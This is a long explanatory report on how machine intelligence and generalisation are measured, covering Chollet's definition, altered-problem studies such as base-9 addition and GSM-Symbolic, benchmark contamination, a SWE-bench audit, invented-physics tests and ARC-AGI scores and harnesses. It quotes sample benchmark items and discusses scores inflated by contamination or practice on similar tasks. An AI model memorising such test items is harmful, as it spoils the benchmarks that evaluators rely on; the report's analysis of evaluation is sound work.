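π is the agent, or whatever is acting, and μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and the sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward is finite. Environments with shorter descriptions get more weight, as in Solomonoff's ideal predictor. An environment with a 10-bit description gets a weight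 of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit description gets about one in a million, so success in the first counts as much as success in 1,024 environments like the second.

An agent that learns slowly scores lower on Legg and Hutter's measure because it misses rewards while it is learning. But the measure has no separate penalty for practice, and no penalty for built-in knowledge. A machine like Block's, with a long enough list of good actions for many environments, could score high on this measure and zero on Chollet's.

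*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) describes two further problems. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, so changing the language changes the scores. The weights also favour simple environments so strongly that those with descriptions of up to 100 bits almost completely determine the score, although nearly all environments are more complex than that.

Chollet objects to measuring intelligence on a single absolute scale. People are good at finding a short route through a small set of points on a map, but when researchers asked for the longest route instead, people did worse than one of the simplest possible rules, going to the farthest remaining point each time. Human intelligence seems to fit the tasks that people evolved to handle and many related ones, so Chollet thinks comparing systems makes sense only over a stated range of tasks. His own score therefore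 depends on which tasks somebody thinks are worth including.

### Sutskever's second student

In November 2025, Sutskever made a complaint about models that was close to Chollet's. He described two programming students, one who practised for 10,000 hours and one who practised for 100, and said he thought models resembled the first. When Patel asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours, Sutskever said such people have "it", and that he had known one as an undergraduate.

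That names the difference without explaining it. In Chollet's terms, the second student might be better at learning, or might have started with more relevant knowledge, perhaps from years of mathematics. We can't tell which from the number of hours, just as we couldn't tell from the number of examples for learners A and B. Patel suggested that a model might get its 10,000 hours of practice from pretraining, because the practice is already somewhere in the text.

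Sutskever also compared models with teenagers. He said that by the age of 15, a person has seen a tiny fraction of the data used to pretrain a model and knows much less, but knows it "much more deeply" and doesn't make some of the mistakes that models make. Somebody who hears 20,000 words a day for 15 years hears roughly 110 million words. A model trained on ten trillion tokens is trained on about 90,000 times as much text. This comparison leaves out what the teenager has seen and touched, and what evolution supplied. It also counts all of the model's text, much of which is irrelevant to any given task.

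Sutskever gave the example of a user who asks a model to fix a bug. The model apologises and introduces a second bug. When asked to fix that one, it apologises again and brings back the first. Sutskever found it hard to see how systems with such high test scores could make these mistakes. One explanation he offered was that developers, perhaps unintentionally, design their reinforcement learning tasks with the public tests in mind. Combined with poor generalisation, this could produce models that do better on tests than at work. If he was right, developers were already familiar with the kinds of questions on the tests, even though the models had not seen those questions before.

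Sutskever's earlier argument that predicting text well enough requires understanding is compatible with all of this, since a learner could need vast amounts of data and still end up understanding a great deal. But if understanding comes only with much better prediction, developers need a way to keep improving prediction, and Sutskever now thought that pretraining would run out of data. He also didn't believe that a hundred times more scale would transform everything, and he expected progress to depend on finding new methods. Developers have since replaced the models he was describing, so applying his complaint to the models of late 2026 would require new evidence.

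### Knowledge as part of intelligence

Many psychologists would say Chollet leaves out half of intelligence. In 1971 Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid intelligence, which people use to reason about unfamiliar problems, from crystallised intelligence, the abilities they acquire through experience, such as reading and writing. Both are part of the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, now the leading account of human cognitive abilities. Chollet thinks crystallised abilities are hard to tell apart from skills and wants tests of AI to leave them out. He argues that a system that learns efficiently should have no trouble acquiring them.

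In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues count knowledge directly toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Drawing on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, they score a system in ten areas worth 10% each, including general knowledge, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning and storing long-term memories. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored a little under 60%. GPT-5 did very well on knowledge but got almost nothing for storing new memories.

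But adding up the scores from each area can hide a serious weakness. A system with full marks in nine areas and none for memory storage would get 90%, even though it could never learn anything lasting from experience. Sutton and Byrnes would probably not consider it nearly finished.

Still, knowledge matters for many purposes. If you collapse in the street, an experienced doctor would help you more than a brilliant student who could learn medicine in record time. Knowledge also helps people learn, as algebra does for a student of physics. Chollet's formula treats this help as a head start and discounts it, so learning algebra can lower a student's score on the physics course. That is reasonable if the aim is to compare two learners' efficiency, but odd if the score is supposed to include everything we mean by intelligence. Chollet says his definition is not the "one true" definition. In *On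 a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his work, one speaker takes a sensible middle position, doubting that intelligence is only efficient learning of skills but finding it hard to deny that such learning is a sign of it.

### How new a new problem is

Testing a system on new situations is also difficult because no situation is wholly new. Special relativity used clocks and measuring rods, and a puzzle that nobody has seen before still has familiar shapes, colours or words in it. If "new" means having nothing in common with the past, no system could show that it handles new situations. If it means only that the exact question hasn't appeared before, 417 + 268 is new to almost any program trained on other sums.

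Chollet's formula measures the degree of novelty of one task relative to another. Novelty is the share of the shortest program for the second task that you would still have to write if you already had the shortest program for the first. If a multiplying program takes 400 bits from scratch but only 100 when it can use an adding program, the novelty of multiplication for somebody who can add is 100/400, or 0.25. Adding longer numbers has a novelty of zero, since the same program works, and chess probably has a novelty close to 1.

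This explains why changing the numbers in a sum is a weaker test than changing the method needed to solve it. But it doesn't give testers a usable number, because the shortest programs are unknown and their lengths depend partly on the programming language, which matters a lot when the programs are short. To test a language model, they would also have to know which relevant programs it had already learned. So researchers have to describe what they changed and argue that the old solution is no longer enough.

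A task can be difficult without being new. A model may fail to multiply two 50-digit numbers because it makes a mistake in a method it knows, such as a carrying error, and we would learn little from that failure about whether it can handle new situations.

### The slow learner that can do everything

A system might need 10,000 examples where a person needs ten, but eventually do every job as well as the best human. Chollet would give it a low score for intelligence. That score would matter little to an employer who could generate 10,000 examples overnight, or to someone whose job the system took.

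Chollet separates intelligence from potential, which is the highest skill a system can reach on a task. Besides efficiency with examples, he mentions efficiency in time, energy and computation. A program that learns a game from 10,000 practice games in an hour uses more examples than a person who learns it from 100 games over a month, but it takes less time.

Learning efficiently from examples matters most when they are scarce. Doctors facing a new disease may have only 30 patients to learn from, and physicists in 1904 had no earlier discoveries of relativity to practise on. A slow learner could succeed in these cases only if something it had learned from other subjects carried over. So a learner that needs 10,000 examples of each task can't learn every task, because some tasks don't have that many.

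The objection holds against using Chollet's score to predict the economic effects or dangers of AI, because a system can be very useful or very harmful by doing tasks it has practised a lot. But skill at those tasks is much weaker evidence of whether the system could make a discovery.

### Generality instead of intelligence

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) would prefer to stop measuring intelligence. They compared models' scores on the ARC puzzles with their standing on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer, and found that models that did better on one often didn't do better on the other. ARC scores also had little connection with performance on tasks such as answering questions and extracting information from text. They conclude that an intelligence test may not tell users which model will be useful. Chollet says that a good test should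 predict performance on real tasks, so these results may count against ARC, but voters' preferences are also a poor measure of whether a model can solve unfamiliar problems.

Their alternative is generality, which they first define as a model's average performance over a specified range of tasks. This definition requires neither a permanent list of important tasks nor a hidden quality called intelligence. They illustrate it with three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One trains for all three games and succeeds. Another trains only for handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for a single "athletic intelligence" behind all the games, but no such quality can meet their conflicting demands. The example shows how someone could aim for breadth without believing in general intelligence, but it can't show that general intelligence doesn't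 exist, because they built the conflict between the games into it.

Dhar and colleagues recognise that models with the same average score can differ in important ways. One model might solve every easy task and no hard ones, while another solves half of each, and both would average 50%. The first is at least predictable, since it solves everything up to some level of difficulty and nothing above it. To capture this difference, the researchers plot each model's success against task difficulty, and count a model as more general if its successes are less spread out along the difficulty scale.

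Their formula for this second measure gives a generality of about 3.5 to a model that solves every task up to difficulty 1, but only about 1.2 to one that solves every task up to difficulty 2. The second model scores lower because its successes cover a wider range of difficulty, even though it can solve everything the first can and more. Generality is therefore useful only alongside a measure of how hard a task the model can solve.

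Generality is worth measuring when choosing a model for everyday work, since users seldom care how a model acquired its skills. But Dhar and colleagues explicitly define generality as breadth of performance, not as generalisation in the sense used in theories of learning. A stored list of answers to every task in the chosen range would therefore get a perfect average score, just as Block's machine would pass a Turing Test. To find out whether a model can do more than such a list, a tester has to give it tasks that its developers did not foresee.

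## Altered versions of familiar problems

Inventing tasks that no developer foresaw is difficult, so many researchers alter a familiar problem instead. They keep the reasoning the problem needs and change whatever a model could have remembered, such as the numbers, the wording or one of the rules. Researchers often treat a fall in score as a sign of recall, because a model that works out its answers should do about as well as before.

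But the size of the fall doesn't show how much a model has memorised. Suppose a model can work out 80 of the 100 questions on a public test and has also memorised the answers to 50 of them, chosen at random. It gets about 90 right: the 80 it can work out and about half of the other 20. On 100 new questions of the same kind, it gets 80. The score falls by only about 10 points, although the model had memorised half the public test, because memorising helped only on the questions it couldn't work out.

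### Addition in base 9

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, altered 11 kinds of task, including addition. We normally write numbers in base 10, with ten digits, and carry when a column reaches ten. Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, and you carry when a column reaches nine. To add 417 and 268 in base 9:

1. 7 + 8 makes fifteen, which is one nine with six left over, so write 6 and carry 1.
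2. 1 + 6 + 1 makes eight, so write 8.
3. 4 + 2 makes six, so write 6.

The answer is 686 instead of the familiar 685. The method is the one children learn at school, with a single number changed.

The researchers tested GPT-4 and three other models of the time on 1,000 two-digit sums in each of five bases. GPT-4 did best overall. The table shows the percentage it got right when asked only for the answer, when told to think step by step, and when the prompt also included 16 worked examples.

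| Base | Answer only | Step by step | Step by step, with 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3 | 60.2 | 99.9 |
| 9 | 23.4 | 38.6 | 88.4 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 99.9 |
| 11 | 38.4 | 56.5 | 86.9 |
| 16 | 63.0 | 74.0 | 88.7 |

GPT-4 might have misunderstood what base 9 was. To check, the researchers asked it which number comes after a given one in that base, and it was right 90% of the time. Misunderstanding can therefore explain only a small part of the fall.

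Arithmetic in base 9 is hardly more difficult than in base 8, yet GPT-4 did much worse at it when given no worked examples. Programmers use bases 8 and 16, so the model had probably trained on far more text about them than about bases 9 and 11. This comparison is better evidence that familiarity matters than the comparison with base 10, because children practise base 10 and a great deal of text uses it.

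However, the fall doesn't show that GPT-4 had memorised its base-10 totals. The adding program from the start of this report can add any two numbers in base 10, but it always carries at ten, so it would get every base-9 sum with a carry wrong. It would score 100% on the familiar task and close to zero on the altered one without having memorised any totals. A low score in base 9 shows only that a method doesn't extend to a new base. GPT-4 also adapted fairly well once it had examples to follow.

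On most of the other tasks, the models did worse on the altered version but still better than chance. Chess was one of the worst cases. GPT-4 could tell whether a four-move opening was legal 87.8% of the time, but only 53.6% of the time when the knights and bishops had swapped starting places, where guessing would give 50%. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model. They also found that models that did better on the usual tasks generally did better on the altered ones, so the usual scores were still somewhat informative.

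An altered task can also be harder in itself. For example, the researchers asked models for a particular note of a well-known tune in an unusual key. A musician might recall the note in the usual key and then shift it, which takes two steps instead of one. But some altered tasks may have appeared in the training text, which would make the drop in performance smaller than it would be on tasks absent from that text.

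### People and unfamiliar content

People also reason less well about unfamiliar things. The best-known demonstration is the psychologist Peter Wason's selection task. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. Most get this wrong. The answer is A and 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule.

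People do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be at least 18, and the cards represent a beer drinker, a cola drinker, a 25-year-old and a 16-year-old. Most people see that they should check the beer drinker's age and what the 16-year-old is drinking. The logic is the same as with the letters and numbers.

GPT-4 showed a similar weakness when Wu's group rewrote the premises of logic problems to contradict common sense. Its accuracy fell from 98.8% to 82.7%. A fall like this doesn't prove that a system can't reason, unless the results from Wason's cards also prove that most people can't. People and models may both reason partly with the help of familiar content.

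That doesn't make the models' results equivalent to people's. Wu and colleagues suggest that people might do worse on altered tasks under time pressure but could handle them with enough time to think and revise. This is plausible for base 9, since anyone who can add on paper can follow the three steps above, but the researchers didn't test any people. Without human scores, we can't tell how much of the drop in GPT-4's scores is due to the altered tasks being harder for everyone.

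### New school problems

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did include people. Its starting point was GSM8K, a public set of about 8,500 word problems that OpenAI released in 2021 and that became a standard test of mathematical reasoning. For a new set called GSM1k, the company Scale AI had people write 1,205 problems in the same style, without help from any language model, and kept them private. In one problem, a man bought six shares at $40 each, and the task is to find the price he must get for each share to make $24.

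The researchers matched the old and new problems by the number of steps and the size of the answers. People asked to pick out the new problem from a group of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. Fourteen others solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.07 old ones and 4.36 new ones. The new problems were probably no harder, so a model's lower score on them is fairly good evidence that it had been helped by seeing the old problems, or something close to them, before.

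The worst models scored 8% lower on the new problems, while the leading models of 2024 did about equally well on both sets. Models that were more likely to reproduce the text of GSM8K questions also tended to drop more, which suggests that they had partly memorised the test. But even these models could solve new problems. Microsoft's small model Phi-2 dropped by 6% and still got more than half of them right.

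Two things could explain why the leading models' scores didn't fall. Their developers might have been better at keeping test questions out of the training data, or the models might have become good enough not to need memorised answers. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only model from the French company Mistral whose score showed no sign of falling. It would be odd for Mistral to have cleaned the data only for its largest model.

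### Different numbers and small kiwis

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), a study mostly by Apple researchers, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and filled each with 50 different combinations of names and numbers. Of the 25 models tested, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the study. Changing the numbers affected scores more than changing the names.

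Mirzadeh and colleagues also tested problems with an added detail that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell for every model on problems like this, by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini. They suggested that the models were copying reasoning steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

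They also thought it was telling that a model's score varied so much between the 50 sets of new questions. For Gemma 2 9B, the best and worst sets were more than 12 points apart, but luck alone can produce a gap that large. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right, its score on 100 questions will typically vary by about 4 points either way, and the best and worst of 50 such scores will often be more than 15 points apart. The variation would be smaller if the model always got some questions right and others wrong, but we would still expect a good deal of it. The ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* uses the Apple study to argue for better statistics.

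Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the main experiment on 20 of the models. They compared each original question with its own 50 versions, since some questions are much harder than others. Only eight models had a statistically significant change in accuracy. The altered problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, although the Apple researchers had tried to keep the numbers similar. When Długosz and colleagues allowed for the larger numbers, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

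Długosz and colleagues then varied the worked examples in the prompt. Some versions reworded the solutions, others listed the known quantities first, and others asked for a short program to do the arithmetic. For five of the eight models, the change was no longer significant under any of the alternatives. This is hard to reconcile with a general inability to reason. However, a small fall is difficult to detect with only 100 original questions, so there may still have been one. The researchers also left out OpenAI's models and the problems with an added sentence.

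In March 2026, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a LessWrong post, reran those problems on newer models (GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5). It reproduced the original fall in accuracy, but the fall was much smaller after removing questions in which the added sentence might reasonably affect the answer. If a problem mentioned that five kiwis had been squashed, for example, a careful pupil might well subtract them, especially since school problems seldom include a number for no reason. Subtracting the kiwis that were merely small is more clearly a mistake.

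### Leaked questions and faulty tests

In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) looked for contamination more directly. They searched the web for each of 513 questions from MMLU, the multiple-choice test used in one of the persona experiments. They counted a question as contaminated if the search results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word strings. By this rule, 13.8% of the questions were contaminated.

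The estimate that contamination raised scores by about 4 percentage points comes from multiplying the accuracy, the share of contaminated questions and a fixed factor of 0.4. It isn't based on measuring whether any model did better on the contaminated questions, so it is weak evidence of how much contamination helped.

In a second experiment, GPT-4o rewrote 100 other MMLU questions, once in different words and once by describing the main subjects indirectly instead of naming them. Six models averaged 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on the reworded questions and 54.5% on the indirect ones. Qwen3-235B's score fell from 83.3% to 68.8% on the indirect questions. GPT-4o's score rose from 58.8% to 67.7% on the questions it had reworded.

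Some of the fall may be due to recall, but an indirect question can also be harder. Answering "Which general lost at Waterloo?" takes one more step than answering a question that names Napoleon. GPT-4o may also have introduced mistakes when rewriting the questions, which would lower the score of a model that knew the right answers. The subjects with the largest falls were not clearly the most contaminated. Accuracy in law dropped by 19.8 points, although the professional subjects as a group had slightly less contamination than average.

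DeepSeek-R1, a model built for reasoning, got 29.2% of the original questions right, where random guessing among four options would give 25%. Reddy M and Karmakar take this as a sign that the model had stored the ideas in the questions without their exact wording. A fault in the scoring seems more likely. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and a program that expects a single letter could easily misread its output.

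In a third experiment, the researchers removed a word from each question and asked the models to supply it. The models found the exact word 47.4% of the time on average, which the researchers compared with a chance of about 0.002% for a word picked at random. But next-token prediction trains models to fill gaps, and they can often do so in sentences they have never seen. The researchers also hid one wrong option and asked for its text, which the models reproduced exactly 14.2% of the time. This is usually harder without having seen the question, but if the other options are 2, 4 and 8, the missing one may well be 16. A fairer baseline than random chance would be the models' success at filling gaps in newly written questions.

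A test can suffer from contamination and faulty questions at the same time. SWE-bench Verified gives a model real problems from software projects and runs automatic tests on its repairs. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark and said it was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* and The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* report that OpenAI found leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems (27.6% of the set) that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions.

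That makes at least 82 faulty problems out of 500, so even a perfect programmer could lose up to about 16 percentage points. The two defects can also make each other worse. Suppose a test accepts a repair only if a new function has a particular name, which the problem doesn't mention. A good programmer would probably choose another name and fail, while a model that remembered the official repair would pass even if it programmed less well.

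### Invented physics

Researchers can also change the laws of nature. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, gave three models descriptions of worlds with unfamiliar physics and asked them to work out the laws. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer ones have since overtaken. Each trial had four stages:

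1. Induction: the model reads 10 to 12 everyday observations and proposes rules that explain them all.
2. Formulation: it rewrites the rules precisely enough for somebody else to apply them.
3. Prediction: it uses them to predict what happens in new situations.
4. Review: it looks for mistakes in its earlier work.

Every stage began in a new session, and the model received only the final text of the earlier stages. It had to avoid words such as "acceleration" and "energy", so it couldn't simply reuse the usual theory. This task requires more than the planetary-orbit experiment did, because the model has to state the law itself. Claude and GPT models judged the results, and a human audit settled their disagreements.

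In the first world, force is proportional to speed instead of acceleration, so F = mv replaces Newton's F = ma. A block moves at full speed as soon as someone pulls it and stops when the pull ends. The second world follows Aristotle's physics, in which heavy things fall faster and smoke rises because that is its natural direction. In the third, called Decay World, measurable quantities such as the swing of a pendulum and the temperature of a sealed cup all shrink by 1% per second.

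| World | Trials passed | Trials with mistakes in stages 1–3 | Of those, reviews that found no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| F = mv | 6 of 15 | 6 | 5 |
| Aristotle | 6 of 15 | 9 | 7 |
| Decay World | 0 of 15 | 15 | 10 |

The low pass rate in the first world is partly due to strict marking. In nine of the 15 trials, the model found the right rules, stated them properly and made correct predictions. Three of those nine, all by GPT-5.5, failed only because the rules it wrote were repetitive or badly organised. Gemini made a more serious mistake in four of its five trials. It brought back F = ma even though the observations contradicted it, which is good evidence that familiar physics was interfering.

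Success in this world is also less surprising because F = mv is partly familiar. An object pulled through thick syrup moves at a speed roughly proportional to the pull, and physics textbooks discuss such cases. The models may have adapted something they already knew, which is still generalisation, but a smaller step than inventing a new law.

Aristotle's physics appears in many texts, usually as an example of a mistake. Most failures here came from using later physics. For example, Claude once predicted that a feather would fall straight down in a chamber without air, when it should have said that empty space is impossible. But one answer lost credit for saying that it would not import the standard result, because Zhang counted any mention of a forbidden idea as using it, even if the answer rejected the idea. This scoring rule penalises a model for breaking the rules of the test as well as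 for reasoning badly.

In Decay World, the swing of a weight on a spring shrinks by 1% per second, so a 10 cm swing falls to about 3.7 cm after 100 seconds (10 × 0.99^100). The models made 60 numerical predictions about new situations. All had the right direction, which isn't very impressive in a world where everything shrinks, and 37 also had the right size. The other 23 had the wrong size, usually because the model assumed that a hidden energy was shrinking and calculated the rest from that. In ordinary physics, a spring's energy depends on the square of its swing, so if the energy shrank by 1% per second, the swing would still be about 6 cm after 100 seconds.

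These errors suggest that the models were falling back on familiar formulas. However, it isn't entirely clear which quantities the rule covers. If the side of a square shrinks by 1% per second, its area has to shrink by about 2%, so the two can't both follow the rule. Some of the wrong answers may therefore come from a reasonable choice about where to apply it.

The result of 0 out of 15 also makes the models look worse than they were. A trial passed only if every prediction was right, including four numerical ones. If each numerical prediction has an independent 62% chance of being right, all four will be right only about 15% of the time. The model also had to pass the induction and formulation stages, and the hardest part of induction was seeing that one rate governed all the different objects.

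The reviews are more worrying, since a scientist needs to notice when their own theory is wrong. In each world, the model reported no mistake in at least two-thirds of the flawed trials. But each model had only five trials per world, and Zhang doesn't give human scores for comparison. Physics students given the same observations might also find it hard to set aside Newtonian physics, or to spot the errors in a theory they had just written.

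## The ARC puzzles and games

Chollet published his coloured-grid puzzles in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit he founded with Mike Knoop, has since released two harder versions, ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, and tests new models on all three. By November 2026 the best scores on both harder versions had risen from almost nothing to above 95%.

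### A grid puzzle

Each puzzle gives a few examples, typically two to six, of an input grid and the output it turns into. The solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new input. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) mentions some typical rules, such as moving objects as if gravity pulled them, or removing everything except the largest structure. A puzzle with the second of these rules might go like this:

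1. The first input has a blue shape of six cells on the left and a red shape of two on the right. Only the blue shape is in the output, so the rule could be "keep blue", "keep the left one" or "keep the largest".
2. The second input has a red shape of five cells on the left and a blue shape of three on the right. Only the red shape remains, which rules out "keep blue".
3. In the third example the larger shape is on the right, and it is again the one that remains. This rules out "keep the left one".
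4. The new input has a yellow L of seven cells and a green square of four. The solver draws a grid containing only the yellow L, in its original place.

The solver needs to see touching cells as one object and to compare sizes, but doesn't need any facts or vocabulary. Chollet tried to limit the puzzles to basic ideas of this kind, which psychologists call core knowledge. Memorising the answers to old puzzles doesn't help much, because the next puzzle has a different rule. But the format stays the same and similar ideas recur, so a solver can still get better at ARC puzzles with practice.

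Developers made language models more than 10,000 times larger between 2020 and early 2024, yet the best score on ARC-AGI-1 stayed around 34%, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 88%. People score about 85%, according to Sherwood News.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It uses the same kind of grids, but the solver may have to apply several rules in sequence or work out what a symbol stands for. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. The Decoder reported that the team that won the 2024 ARC competition with 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1 scored 3% on the new puzzles.

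### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 simple video games. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes their design. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. A model's instructions begin, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

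One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A player has to work out by experimenting which part of the picture they control, where to go and what happens when they meet a guard. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go".

They also checked that the games differed from one another. They considered two games too similar if one program could play both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. If the separate programs were 400 lines each, the joint program would have to be 400 lines or fewer. The check is a rough version of Chollet's measure of novelty, but it can't measure how much a game resembles everything in a model's training data.

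The score depends on how many actions a model takes to finish each level, compared with a typical person who finished it:

level score = (human actions ÷ model's actions)²

If the person needed 10 actions and the model needs 20, the model gets 25% for that level. Later levels count for more, so a model that matches people on the first two of five levels and fails the rest gets 20% for the game. A score of 30% therefore doesn't mean a model won 30% of the games.

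ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, which is true of people as a group. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. OpenAI estimated that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. At least two people also solved each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, though not the same two each time. For the private puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two testers scored 97% and 98%, and that at least one of them solved each puzzle.

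The following scores are from ARC Prize's own tests, on puzzles and games that it doesn't publish. Most are listed in ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Test | Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
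| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (99.09%) and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (97.72%) also scored near 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in November. The results list doesn't show which harness each model used, but its figure for GPT-6 Astra is 99.95%, so the other scores near 100% may also come from the Provider Adapter. The Brazilian site TecStudio reported that users were finding faults in GPT-6.2 despite its perfect score (*GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas*, 2026).

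### The two harnesses

Astra's two scores differ because the two harnesses let it remember different things. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) examined why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly. ARC Prize's official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again before each move. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the model could no longer see the oldest moves either.

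OpenAI turned on two features that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long record instead of dropping its beginning. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the company presented this as better than Claude Opus 5's 30.16%. But ARC Prize tested Opus 5 on the hidden games, which are harder than the public ones. With the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones.

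Chollet accepted features as fair if they were available to all users and not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the test. ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses, which it explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness, which is better for comparing models, gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model selects which notes to keep. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features that a developer built for its model, so it better indicates what the model can do in a product.

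With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored with maximum effort in the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats this as evidence that the software mattered more than the reasoning. Memory clearly made a large difference. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% on easier games with a similar arrangement, so the harness can't fully explain Astra's score. Astra also scored eight times as much as Sol in the Standard harness. And Astra may still reason when its effort is set to "none", since it can work things out in the replies it writes.

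OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3". Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested people might one day look back on Astra as the model with which AGI arrived. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but says, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. It also points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

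### Evidence that models learn new games

Astra did well on hidden games, so it can't have succeeded just by memorising solutions to the 25 public ones. ARC Prize deliberately made the hidden games different from the public ones, with a wider range of mechanics. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed the level, so it leaves out those who got stuck. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even when they could win.

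Astra's notes also suggest that it figured out how the games worked. It recorded positions, rules and unfinished plans in a compact notation it made up during play. When the researchers gave it a place to run code, it first wrote a program to find its way through the maze in tu93. It then added rules for fighting guards and a model of how the patrols moved, and checked its predictions against what happened on the screen.

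Playing an unfamiliar game is closer to doing science than predicting the next word in a textbook, because the model has to correct its own theory of the game. In the invented-physics tests, models often failed to detect errors in theories they had just written. Games make such errors easier to detect, because an unexpected result after a move can reveal one immediately.

OpenAI's article also mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol, despite its low ARC score, had beaten Pokémon FireRed. Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, had already argued in a 2025 talk summarised by AI Engineer that familiar games are a poor test of new learning, because material about Pokémon is in the training data.

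### Practice on similar puzzles

The rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores is weaker evidence of generalisation because developers can generate practice puzzles. A model generates a task in the same style and attempts it, and developers train the model on the reasoning that led to a correct answer. A program can check the answers, so developers can repeat this for millions of tasks. Even if none of these tasks is in the hidden test set, a model might practise on so many similar ones that it has little left to work out during the test.

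In *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize says it believes something like this happened with both grid tests, whether or not developers intended it. Its main example is Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Models receive the puzzles as rows of numbers, each standing for a colour. The prompt didn't mention ARC or specify which number meant which colour, yet Deep Think correctly referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning.

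This shows that the model recognised the format, but not that Google had trained it to pass the test. The model could have learned the colour code from public ARC puzzles and discussions of them, which had been online since 2019. Knowing the code also doesn't reveal the rule of a new puzzle.

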